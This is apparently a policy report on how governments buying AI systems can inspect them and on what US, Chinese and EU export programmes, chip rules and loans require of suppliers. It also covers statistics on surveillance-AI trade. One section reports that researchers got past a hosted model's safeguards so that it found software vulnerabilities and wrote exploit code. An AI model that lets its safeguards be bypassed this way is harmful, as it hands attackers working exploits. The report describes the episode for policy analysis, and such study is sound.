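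Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve European audit offices used more than 92 questions to compare their governments' preparations for AI. The countries ranged from Albania and North Macedonia to France and Switzerland. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) reports that all the governments were short of AI experts and that fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for oversight, but only about half had published guidelines. Governments measured the success of their projects mainly by efficiency and did not consistently monitor how well the models performed. Some offices could not get answers to every question. Since the shortage of experts extends to wealthy countries such as Switzerland, poorer buyers such as El Salvador probably have too few as well.

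How much this matters depends on what an auditor is looking for. Jan Roar Beckstrom, chief data scientist at Norway's audit office, told the congress that AI is an IT system and that auditors are used to auditing IT systems. An audit in Quetta, Pakistan, partly supports this view. It found that 600–800 of the city's safe city cameras were not working, and that officials had awarded the project to a bidder with lower technical and financial scores, according to Dawn's *Major anomalies found in Quetta Safe City Project* (2025). Auditors can find broken cameras, which are a serious fault, without understanding neural networks, but they would need statistical skills to measure the error rate of the working ones. According to the guide to auditing machine learning, first published in 2020, auditors should also know the common programming languages and have access to considerable computing power.

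Audit offices also have a weakness unrelated to AI. IDI, which helps such offices develop, found in its 2023 survey that their independence had declined for the third time in a row and that their access to information was still falling. One in ten of the offices that replied reported interference against its leadership. An office in that position is unlikely to choose a system the president favours for its first AI audit.

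### The Partnership on AI's account

Dias's February 2026 brief for the Partnership on AI gives the most detailed account of what inspectors lack. It draws on documents, a working group and interviews with 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The interviewees came from civil society, universities and firms that provide assurance (testing, auditing and documentation that give others reason to trust a system). They know the obstacles well, but they also stand to gain from more spending on assurance. None were government buyers, so the brief is weak evidence of how often ministries attempt inspection, though it is good evidence of why inspection is difficult.

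Dias divides the capacity gaps into time, infrastructure and skills. Devising a suitable test can take months. Testing a medium or large model typically requires at least 4–8 high-memory GPUs, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI. Renting computing power abroad solves part of the problem, but data protection laws may forbid an inspector from sending patients' records there. Surveys of the people affected need less equipment but require careful consent procedures, especially on sensitive subjects. In many countries, the bodies that certify other products lack the money and staff to take on AI, and do not yet fully understand the new AI standards.

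The first legal and political hurdle is a lack of demand. Where no law requires assurance, demand has to come from local AI developers, and developing countries have few of them. One interviewee said that mainly companies with international clients bother with assurance, because of rules such as the European Union's AI Act. This is slight evidence for the California effect, though it concerns firms that sell to strict markets, not the governments that buy from them.

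Standards could create demand, but Dias warns against making them too strict. Local assessors often lack internationally recognised credentials and would go out of business if the law required them. The buyer would then depend on foreigners for the inspection as well as the product. Developing countries also have little say over the standards. In 2024, 118 countries were not party to any of seven prominent non-UN AI governance initiatives.

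Dias proposes that a country first assess its own AI risks and decide which qualities to check, then choose suitable methods, build skills and equipment, set criteria through laws or standards, and cooperate with other countries. A country short of money should start with critical uses such as health care, education and finance. Free software can save a lot of work. The British and Singaporean institutes publish testing tools, and an Indian group, Tattle, adapted an existing benchmark into more than 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate speech and sex crimes.

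Another, more doubtful proposal comes from Dias, who suggests starting with the supplier's organisation when a system is too difficult to test, for example by checking whether the supplier follows an international standard for managing AI risks. This is cheap, and it may expose a firm that keeps no records. But a firm with excellent procedures can still sell a product that fails on Salvadoran patients. A health ministry with one doctor and a few hundred old case files would probably learn more by trying the system on those files.

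Dias also accepts that many governments cannot do the work themselves and argues that they should support and supervise private assessors, universities and civil society groups. Supervising them still requires someone in the ministry who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. The brief does not estimate the cost of its five groups of proposals, so it is hard to say which a poor country could afford.

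### Training and pooling

Most existing programmes train people. IDI ran one for audit offices between 2022 and 2025, and 33 offices nominated 66 staff. Participants had completed 19 technology audits by January 2025, according to IDI's *LOTA*. Most of the examples it lists are audits of ordinary IT systems, such as vehicle registration in Bhutan and customs in Kosovo. The clearest example involving a system likely to contain AI is Pakistan's audit of a safe city authority. IDI has since renamed the programme to give AI more prominence. IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Relevant SAIs* (2026) counts 626 audit staff in long-term training, including training in subjects such as auditing development goals.

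Germany's development agency tested a method for assessing AI risks in six settings across Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The non-profit AI Safety Asia gave two-day courses to senior Indonesian officials and four-day courses to the managers below them. Four days is enough to learn what to ask a supplier, but hardly enough to learn how to check the answers. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* announced a guide for procurement officials based on the experience of more than 50 practitioners and experts. Such guides may be the best value of these programmes, because an audit clause is easy to write before signing and may be impossible to obtain afterwards. The published results for all these programmes cover the people trained and documents produced, but not whether the trainees later found a fault in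 an AI system.

Southeast Asia has gone furthest in pooling inspection work. The regional association ASEAN has a common template for assessing AI risks, and Singapore has developed a benchmark that covers several of the region's languages. In 2025, Singapore paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers, some from neighbouring countries. A ministry in Laos or Cambodia can use the template and the benchmark without paying to develop them. But it still has to negotiate access to the system it is buying, because no regional body can do that on its behalf without a mandate.

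The United Nations is setting up a Global Fund for AI, and Dias wants assurance to be one of its main purposes. Governments have at least begun to discuss the subject together. About 170 states registered for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. Its themes included capacity-building, transparency and accountability.

### Who pays the inspector

Small states could share an inspectorate, but they may look to a supplier state to finance it. Dias calls support from foreign governments and AI developers critical and writes that an assessor's credibility depends on independence, but does not discuss how an assessor could have both. A supplier state would want its own firms to win orders, so it might appoint lenient inspectors or fund only the tests that its firms pass. It would also learn a great deal about the weaknesses of its customers' systems.

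In the worked example, suppose the inspectors catch half of the foreign firms that pass off the basic system as the safe one, but only a tenth of the firms that do so from the state that pays the inspectors. With a penalty of 13, a foreign firm expects to lose 6.5 by cheating and saves only 3, so it supplies the safe system and charges at least 13. A firm from the paying state expects to lose only 1.3, so it cheats. If it is the only such firm, the certificate protects it from price competition, and it can charge just under 13 for the basic system. Buyers are then worse off than with no inspectorate, when they could have bought the same system for 10.

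Defenders of such an arrangement can reply that even a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough to keep a firm honest if it could also lose later orders. They can add that a purely national inspectorate may not be independent either, as the pressure on audit offices shows. An inspector paid from abroad may be freer to criticise a president's project than one whose salary the president controls.

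Some evidence suggests that funders do not always get the results they might like. Canadian and British public money paid for much of the Global Index on Responsible AI, and Canada ranked behind Brazil, Chile and Uruguay. But no sales depended on that ranking. A funder would have a much stronger incentive to interfere with a test that could lead a national champion to lose a $500 million contract.

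The inspectorate's rules probably matter more than who funds it. Buyers could appoint the director and choose which systems to test. The funder could pay several years in advance, so that it could not cut funding in response to an unwelcome finding. Inspectors could publish their methods and keep enough evidence for another laboratory to repeat any test, which would expose favouritism towards particular firms. It would also help if rival supplier states funded the inspectorate jointly, although the United States and China are unlikely to do so together.

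The buyers could also pay for the inspection office themselves. If ten states each bought two systems a year, the office in the worked example would break even at a contribution of 6 per state. But a state outside the group could read the published findings without contributing, so each member would be tempted to leave. Keeping the findings secret would remove that temptation but weaken the reputations that help keep suppliers honest.

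### Refusals

The most direct evidence of inspection capacity would be a government's refusal of a system that it had tested and found unsafe. None of the indexes records such a refusal. South Africa excluded Starlink and Kenya had doubts about a data centre, but neither case was about safety.

A count of refusals would be a misleading measure of inspection capacity. A government known to inspect well would seldom have to refuse a system, because suppliers would not risk sending it a bad one, and a government that never inspects would not refuse any either. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how many systems each government had tested and what happened after a bad result, including whether the supplier fixed the fault.

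The World Bank used a language model to sort more than 6 million public contracts and identified 17,865 that involved AI (*AI Procurement Contracts*, 2026). Researchers could sample these contracts, read them for audit rights, and ask each buyer for its acceptance test. Some buyers would refuse to answer, and some of the contracts would turn out not to involve AI. But even a few hundred replies would provide a first estimate of how often governments check what they buy.

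## Laws, programmes and contracts: what supplier states ask of their exporters

Buyers can negotiate for audit rights, and supplier states can require their firms to offer them. A supplier state can withhold an export licence, a loan or diplomatic help from a company that sells a system without test results or training. Lenders call this conditionality. The United States, China and the European Union all attach conditions to technology exports, but mostly to protect themselves from rivals, and few of these conditions would help a health ministry find out whether a diagnostic app works.

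### The American exports programme

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, now called the American SI Exports Program. The programme is meant to get American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide, according to the order as quoted by CyberScoop. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible, spoke of American "technology, standards, and values" in a press release from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes exports.

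The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out what applicants had to provide, much of which concerns nationality. A consortium must cover all five layers of a full-stack package and include the firm that supplies the most value in each layer. The lead firm must be American. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, as should at least 51% of the ownership of any company whose AI model is in the package. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American-owned firm deploys and supports it. Firms from a "country of concern" may not take part even as subcontractors, and their open-weight models are excluded. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, takes this category to mean China.

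The ownership tests therefore exclude Alibaba's popular Qwen models. A government that wants to examine a model's weights can still ask for an American model that allows this, but applicants get no credit for offering one. Applicants also do not have to name most of the local contractors who will install and maintain the system, and who may hold its administrator passwords, unless the contractors affect the calculation of American content.

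Commerce decides whether to designate a package by weighing compliance with the programme's rules, the potential to advance the order's goals, national security, and cybersecurity. It uses no scoring formula and sets no limit on the number of packages. Cybersecurity is the closest of these considerations to a safety standard. Applicants have to describe their privacy and security measures and the standards these meet, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a comparable framework that suits the market. This is useful to a foreign hospital because stolen records harm its patients. NIST's security controls also include keeping logs, which inspectors need, but a supplier can keep logs without showing them to the customer.

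None of the four considerations is a test of model safety. Applicants do not have to report an error rate, a trial on people in the target country or an evaluation of what the model could do if misused. The call does not mention NIST's framework for managing the risks of AI. Officials could have raised such matters under "other risk-mitigation considerations" in the paragraph on national security, and perhaps they did. But a company that read the call in April had no reason to commission a test.

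Training for the buyer's staff is optional and falls under "workforce-training or capacity-building components". Applicants could also leave out the buyer's name, because these packages are standing offers. That is sensible, but it means Commerce could not ask whether the eventual customer would be able to inspect what it bought.

Under the call's criteria, proposals have a stronger case if they identify markets where "U.S. engagement can materially influence decisions" by buyers choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. GPPi expects much of the effort to go to large countries where Chinese firms are already established, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. A second bidder can help buyers there if they have some ability to inspect the systems, but applicants get the same credit whether they plan to win by offering better audit rights or a lower price.

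The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications. Commerce designated 33 consortia on 16 November, according to *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, an account of its release by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, some more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The other 45 applications may have fallen short on ownership, security or something else, so the numbers do not show how strict the review was.

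Designated packages get diplomatic support, faster review of export licences and referrals for government finance. The call also describes the packages on the menu as "vetted". Commerce has vetted only their ownership, security measures and benefit to the United States, but a health minister could easily assume that it has checked the diagnoses too. An official label might make ministries as trusting as the students in the credence goods experiment.

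Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, for consortia formed around a particular foreign deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) explained in March that these consortia have to supply only the layers the deal needs. A consortium selling chips and tax software might therefore omit the security layer, unless Commerce adds a rule against it. But a deal-specific application has a known buyer, so Commerce could ask how that buyer will test the system and make support depend on the answer, which it could hardly do for a standing offer.

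Some critics doubt that the programme changes much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Stan reports that Salesforce, which leads one consortium, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Such firms could sell without the programme's label if Commerce attached a condition they disliked. A safety condition would most affect companies that need public credit or a quick export licence.

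### Public credit and the chips for Qatar

The US export bank, EXIM, announced its AI lending initiative in May 2026, promising to speed American systems to foreign markets "before our competitors can gain ground" (EXIM 2026). Exporters now submit a simpler statement of where an export's content comes from, instead of a detailed certificate. For exports that Commerce has designated, the bank also counts some foreign content towards the amount it will finance. In EXIM's example, this increases its support by more than $80 million, or about a third.

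The borrower must still offer a reasonable assurance of repayment. This protects American taxpayers, but a finance ministry can pay every instalment on a system that misdiagnoses patients for years. EXIM's published terms for the initiative include no condition on how well a model performs, so the credit does not favour safe systems over basic ones. If it takes 4 off the price of either system in the worked example, the basic one costs 6 and the safe one 9. The difference is still 3, so a seller that can pass off the basic system as the safe one still gains.

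EXIM did relax its proof-of-origin requirements for the sake of competition, but those requirements matter to American manufacturers and hardly at all to a patient in San Salvador.

The agreement with Qatar has much stricter conditions. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 for American-run data centres in Qatar. The buyers must meet requirements on physical security and remote access and check who their customers are. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance continuously.

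In end-use monitoring, the supplier state checks after delivery how a system is used and by whom. A buyer's public would benefit from similar checks by inspectors who return regularly and can delay the next shipment. In Qatar, however, the announced checks concern who gets access to the chips. The department's announcement mentions no check on whether a system running on them misidentifies a suspect or wrongly refuses someone a benefit. The agreement does show that a supplier state can obtain continuing access if it considers that access important enough to ask for.

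### Two rules on advanced chips

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries. It also covered the weights of the most capable closed models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule 18 months later and imposed new controls.

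| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence for chips | Exporters to most of the world | Exporters to data centres that supply much computing power to companies from China and other listed countries; exporters to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
| Main exception | Close allies | In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or parents that report to Commerce |
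| Model weights | Controlled for the most capable closed models | Earlier control removed |
| Status | Never enforced | In force on publication, open to comment for 60 days |

Both rules guard against diversion, in which chips or computing power reach someone the United States wants to keep them from. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists the dangers as weapons development, espionage, sabotage of computer networks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Some of these could also harm a buyer's public, so the rules give it some indirect protection. But the new rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because they do not pose the same threat to national security. These systems probably affect more people in the buyer states every day than any others, so the exemption suggests that the rule does not aim to protect those people.

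The new rule may make inspection harder. A Brazilian ministry that wants its own data centre needs chips that require a licence, while an American company building one in Brazil can get the same chips without a licence if it reports to the Commerce Department. The ministry may therefore find it easier to rent from the American company. Brazil's audit court is better prepared than most to inspect AI, but its access to machines and logs would then depend on the rental contract. GPPi also raises the possibility that the US government could offer restricted technology on condition that a country buys the rest of the stack from American firms. A country that accepted would find it harder to replace one faulty layer.

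The rule will also create some inspection capacity, though not the kind needed to evaluate AI systems. Data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and Commerce threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Governments in Southeast Asia may therefore have to find officials who can trace the ownership of shell companies, but these officials would not know how to measure the error rate of a face recognition system.

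### The withdrawal of two hosted models

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to hosted models. The AI company Anthropic had launched two versions of one model on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

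Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

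Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that all its customers, foreign and American, lost access to the suspended models. Any ministry abroad that was using Fable 5 had to do without it from that evening. Older models stayed available, which helped users who could switch. Organisations that had built Fable 5 into their own software might have to redirect it to another model, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned particularly about integrations that automatically adopt the newest model.

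The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, it returned with an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that researchers at a US government testing centre had examined the new safeguards and called them extremely strong.

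Foreign users gained from this inspection without paying for it or taking part, because Anthropic put the stricter version on sale everywhere. This is a small example of the California effect. But the new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. A foreign ministry that tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to repeat its tests in July. Its June results could also have mixed answers from two models, because the safeguards send some questions to Opus 4.8.

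The two versions became available again on different terms. On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for international partners. A foreign agency that defends hospitals against hackers might need Mythos 5 at least as much as the approved users, but had to wait for the US government to decide.

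The legal basis is in dispute. Exporters had long relied on three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that Congress is considering a bill to give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items, which suggests that it may not have had that power in June. One customer with employees in Canada has sued. If its reading stands, the government could stop any hosted American model from serving foreigners at a few hours' notice.

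Just Security points out that the US government never published its order and that the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. Foreign buyers therefore had no official explanation to check. Just Security also reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Nobody has shown that this was the reason, but a prudent buyer would still have to consider the risk of a dispute between its supplier and the supplier's government.

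Anthropic's launch terms reflected its own decisions about which topics Fable 5 would not handle and who could apply for the less restricted version. A government can learn from such announcements roughly what a model will refuse to do, but its rights to test the model, get notice of changes or keep an old version running depend on the contract, and contracts like El Salvador's with Google are secret. A clause promising 90 days' notice would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order at once. A more practical clause would require the supplier to keep a tested substitute ready. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids this problem, because nobody can withdraw its copy.

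### China

China offers developing countries a good deal of official cooperation on AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, recount that it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in 2024 and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. They want Washington to compete harder in this field, but concede that China's engagement may have been more symbolic than substantive. Capacity-building could help inspectors if it includes testing models, but these are the Chinese government's promises to other governments, and they do not oblige a Chinese firm to give a customer its test results.

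Chinese developers face detailed rules at home. Wong and Fedasiuk describe controls on training data and model output, as well as registration and review before a service opens to the public. A safety benchmark from a state think tank includes a category for politically sensitive content, such as questions about territory and history. The main regulation, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, applies to services for the public in mainland China, so it does not cover a model that a Chinese company offers only abroad.

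The domestic rules may affect foreign customers indirectly, again through the California effect, because a developer that has trained a model to pass the Chinese review will often export the same model. A Kenyan education ministry, for example, would get an AI tutor screened for its answers about Taiwan but would still not know whether it makes mistakes in Swahili.

China also controls exports of AI technology for its own protection. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has included some speech recognition and personalised recommendation techniques, which firms need a licence to transfer abroad. The conditions on its loans are mainly commercial. Concessional loans from the Export-Import Bank of China, which have paid for some safe city systems, have traditionally required borrowers to buy at least half of the goods and services from China. A borrower that finds a fault in a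 Chinese system therefore cannot easily use the loan to replace it with a foreign one. The requirement closely resembles the American 51% rule for hardware, as each government wants its support to reach its own industry.

### The European Union

The EU has the strictest general law on AI, but it mostly does not apply to systems used outside the Union. The AI Act bans certain practices, including some kinds of social scoring and the mass collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. It covers systems that firms sell or use in the Union, and foreign systems whose output people use there. A European company does not break the act by selling a banned system to a police force on another continent for use only there.

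The text that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 would have addressed this gap by extending the bans to sales abroad by firms located in the Union, but the final act left the clause out. The clause would have protected the public in buyer states even if their governments did nothing, which matters most where the government cares little about the harm.

A different European law does take account of how foreign governments treat their people. The EU's regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military or repressive uses) has covered cyber-surveillance since 2021. If the authorities tell an exporter that a customer may use its surveillance technology for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the exporter needs a licence even if the technology is not on the control list. An exporter that discovers such a risk itself must report it.

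This rule applies only to products designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems, so a firm can argue that it does not cover visible street cameras with face recognition. It also addresses only intentional abuse, so it does not protect a well-meaning ministry from an inaccurate diagnostic app. Even so, among the American, Chinese and European rules considered here, it is the clearest case of a supplier state restricting AI exports to protect the people on whom a foreign government would use them.

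### Whether standards have fallen

Most of these documents never made the safety of the buyer's public a condition, so "race to the bottom", which implies that competition eroded an earlier standard, is a less accurate description. The American exports programme began in 2025 with tests of ownership and cybersecurity, and had no earlier version that examined the models. The paperwork that EXIM cut concerned the origin of goods. China's rules for generative AI never applied to exports.

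The administration's decision to abandon the Diffusion Rule as a burden on American companies fits the idea of a race better. Yet the same administration halted sales of two of the country's most capable models in June and tightened its chip controls in November 2026, when the rivalry with China was no weaker. Governments evidently accept lost exports when they believe their own security is at stake. In the public debate in Washington, critics likewise want national security to come before market share, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*, and neither side raises the safety of foreign patients.

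The European clause on banned systems is the best candidate for a standard that would have protected buyers but was dropped because of competition. But it never became law, and a parliament can lose a clause in negotiations for many reasons. Blaming competition would require evidence that governments or companies opposed the clause because they feared losing orders to foreign firms.

Competition may also have deterred officials from proposing safety conditions at all, if they expected exporters to lose orders as a result. Published rules would not show this, but the comments that companies sent to Commerce in late 2025 might. GPPi found broad support for the exports programme in those comments, though it often depended on how the department designed the programme. Researchers could check whether any company asked for safety tests or training requirements, and whether others objected that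 Chinese sellers would take advantage.

A trial would provide better evidence. Commerce could require an acceptance test and a right to audit in some of the deal-specific packages, preferably chosen at random, and leave them out of the others. If buyers rejected the packages with these clauses more often in favour of Chinese offers, the fear of losing orders would be partly justified. If they did not, the department could add both clauses to every package at little commercial cost.

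## Trade and aid statistics: who sells to whom, and whether rivalry loosens conditions

Until someone runs such a trial, the best statistics concern past deals and loans. Researchers have counted exports of surveillance AI by seller and buyer, which shows where suppliers compete but not what standards they offered. Others have tested whether the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when China was also financing the borrower. Those loans supported policy reforms rather than AI purchases, but researchers can at least count their conditions.

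### Who sells surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which firms from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136. They began with 1,300 sources cited in a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, but only 313 described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms in that report and of other surveillance AI firms in a financial database. Software picked out the exporter, importer and year, and research assistants checked the results.

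China had 250 of the deals (15%) and the United States had 215 (13%). The other 34 exporting countries had the remaining 72%. Germany came second to China in smart city deals, with 124 to China's 158. Buyers therefore had many suppliers to choose from besides China and the United States. Among the 100 largest economies, Chinese firms sold to 83 and American firms to 57.

A country as large as China exports a lot of everything, so these counts do not show that it is unusually strong in surveillance AI. To find out, Beraja and colleagues compared this trade with trade in other frontier technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

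trade = β0 + β1 × China + β2 × AI + β3 × (China × AI) + controls + error

For each exporter, importer and technology, "trade" is 1 if the two countries traded in that technology and 0 otherwise. "China" is 1 if China is the exporter, and "AI" is 1 if the technology is surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between the two countries.

The important term is β3. Suppose a typical exporter sells robots to 50% of countries and surveillance AI to 10%, while China sells robots to 60% and surveillance AI to 70%. The typical exporter's share is 40 points lower for AI than for robots, and China's is 10 points higher, so β3 would be 50 points. In the real data, β3 is 47 points, with a standard error of 3. China was no more likely to export the other technologies than its size and location would predict.

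China's 47-point advantage is over all other exporters, most of which sell little surveillance AI. Its advantage over the United States alone is 17 points. Beraja and colleagues attribute part of it to Chinese police forces, which give their suppliers contracts and large amounts of video for training the software. In earlier work they found that firms became more likely to export after winning such contracts.

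### Which governments buy it

The table shows the average number of deals per importing country in the sample of 100. Strong democracies are those that score at least 7 on Polity, a scale of political regimes that runs from −10 to 10.

| Exporter | Deals per strong democracy | Deals per weak democracy or autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

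Strong democracies made more than twice as many deals as other countries, partly because they are richer. Only the Chinese deals skew toward countries that are not strong democracies.

To measure this tilt, Beraja and colleagues looked only at China's exports and replaced the equation's China term with one for weak democracies and autocracies. China was 22 points more likely to have a surveillance AI deal with such a country than with a strong democracy, after allowing for its trade with both in other frontier technologies. None of those other technologies showed a similar tilt, and Chinese aid did not explain the one in surveillance AI. The American tilt was −1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero.

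The Chinese estimate has a standard error of 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. With controls for the importer's legal system and religion, the range just includes zero. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the two suppliers, which is estimated at 32 points with the same standard error.

In deals up to 2017, American exports tilted towards strong democracies by 23 points. By 2021 the tilt had disappeared, even though Microsoft, Google and IBM had adopted policies restricting such sales, the first in 2018. This might be a race to the bottom, with American firms following their Chinese rivals into markets they had avoided. It might also result from how deals are counted. The equation records only whether two countries have any deal, so a second sale to Germany or Japan adds nothing. Once American firms had sold to many of the strong democracies,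 new links had to come largely from elsewhere.

### Unrest and elections

Political unrest seems to increase demand for Chinese systems. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest from news reports of protests, violence, threats and similar events. When a weak democracy or autocracy had one standard deviation more unrest, its chance of making a surveillance AI deal with China that year rose by 7–10 percentage points, depending on the controls. This is a large increase, because these countries averaged about one Chinese deal every six years. They found no such increase for strong democracies, for American surveillance AI or for China's other frontier technologies.

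Annual data cannot show whether the protests or the contract came first, and a city-wide camera system may take more than a year to negotiate. But deals did not rise in the years before the unrest, so governments do not appear to have bought the systems in anticipation of it. The 7-point estimate, which has the fewest controls, is significant only at the 10% level.

Across 46 weak democracies and autocracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest later saw larger declines in an index of electoral quality, which covers harassment of the opposition, media bias and election monitoring. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more control both imported the technology and weakened elections; they do not claim that the imports caused the decline. Their other results fit this explanation. Imports of Chinese arms also rose with unrest, and imports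 of American surveillance AI were associated with a similar, though less certain, decline in electoral quality.

Only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 with lower imports. These groups are too small to prove much. If imports made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

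### What the deal counts leave out

Beraja and colleagues could find only announced deals. American firms may not announce their sales to autocracies, though the main results changed little when the researchers excluded the United States. A national camera network and a small sale to a private company each count as one deal. The price was known for only about 5% of deals, and among those the median contract was worth about $22 million for both Chinese and other exporters.

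The data also contain no contract terms, error rates or acceptance tests, so they can't show whether a Chinese sale to an autocracy came with better or worse documentation than a German sale to a democracy.

Regime type also doesn't measure inspection capacity. Singapore, which tests AI more actively than most countries, scores well below 7 on Polity, while El Salvador scored at least 7 for most of the period. Regime type is probably a better guide to w, the weight a government gives to harm to its people. If so, the Chinese tilt shows more about the customers' motives than about their ability to check what they bought.

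The study does not test the effect of competition either, because its list of completed deals does not show who else bid. The list could still help researchers choose contracts to compare.

### Chinese aid and World Bank conditions

The closest statistical test of the competition argument comes from development lending. The World Bank often requires reforms in return for a loan, such as publishing budgets or privatising a company, while China says it does not interfere in its borrowers' domestic policies. If competition loosens conditions, the Bank would be expected to require less of governments that can also borrow from China.

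After Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund wanted the country to be more transparent and to stop taking short-term loans backed by oil. Angola instead took a $2 billion loan from China, backed by oil and repayable over 17 years. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, cut a $9.2 billion deal with China to $3 billion and dropped the mining collateral, because it would otherwise have lost debt relief from its Western lenders.

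Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, looked for a general pattern in data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013. As the 2015 working paper explains, Hernandez estimated how the average number of conditions per World Bank project varied with the aid each country had received from China and other donors the year before. The model controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected all of them in the same year, debt, income, and how often a country voted with the United States at the United Nations. The data on Chinese aid came from media reports and began only in 2000. The test excluded Angola because the database had no conditions for it.

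Hernandez found that countries that received more Chinese aid faced fewer conditions, but the size of the effect is unclear. The abstract gives 15% fewer conditions for every percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, which would be a very large effect. The working paper also gives 16% for an increase of one log point, or about 2.7 times as much aid. Both figures seem to be percentage conversions of the same estimate, −0.153.

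That conversion is probably a mistake, because Hernandez describes the estimates as marginal effects, which are numbers of conditions. On that reading, an additional policy area adds a plausible 1.3 conditions to a loan, whereas the conversion would turn the same estimate into a 263% increase. Without the conversion, a 2.7-fold increase in Chinese aid would remove only 0.15 of a condition, or 1–2% of the total for a loan with 8 to 20 conditions.

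Receiving some Chinese aid rather than none could still matter. If Hernandez measured aid in dollars, a country whose Chinese aid rose from zero to $47 million, the yearly average for low-income African countries, would have received nearly three fewer conditions.

Some other results do not fit a simple competition explanation. Hernandez expected richer borrowers to gain more because they have more bargaining power, but Chinese aid reduced conditions only for low-income countries. In the model that included several new donors at once, aid from Kuwait was associated with more conditions, roughly offsetting the Chinese effect. When Hernandez looked at Chinese aid alone and kept only the statistically significant controls, its effect was no longer significant.

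### Attempts to repeat the result

Maroof (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*, tried to replicate the study but could not do so exactly. Using newer data that identified cancelled Chinese projects, Maroof found a smaller effect in Africa. A 2.7-fold increase in Chinese aid reduced the number of binding conditions by 0.06, and an increase from no Chinese aid to $47 million would reduce it by about one. Maroof found no significant effect across 132 countries.

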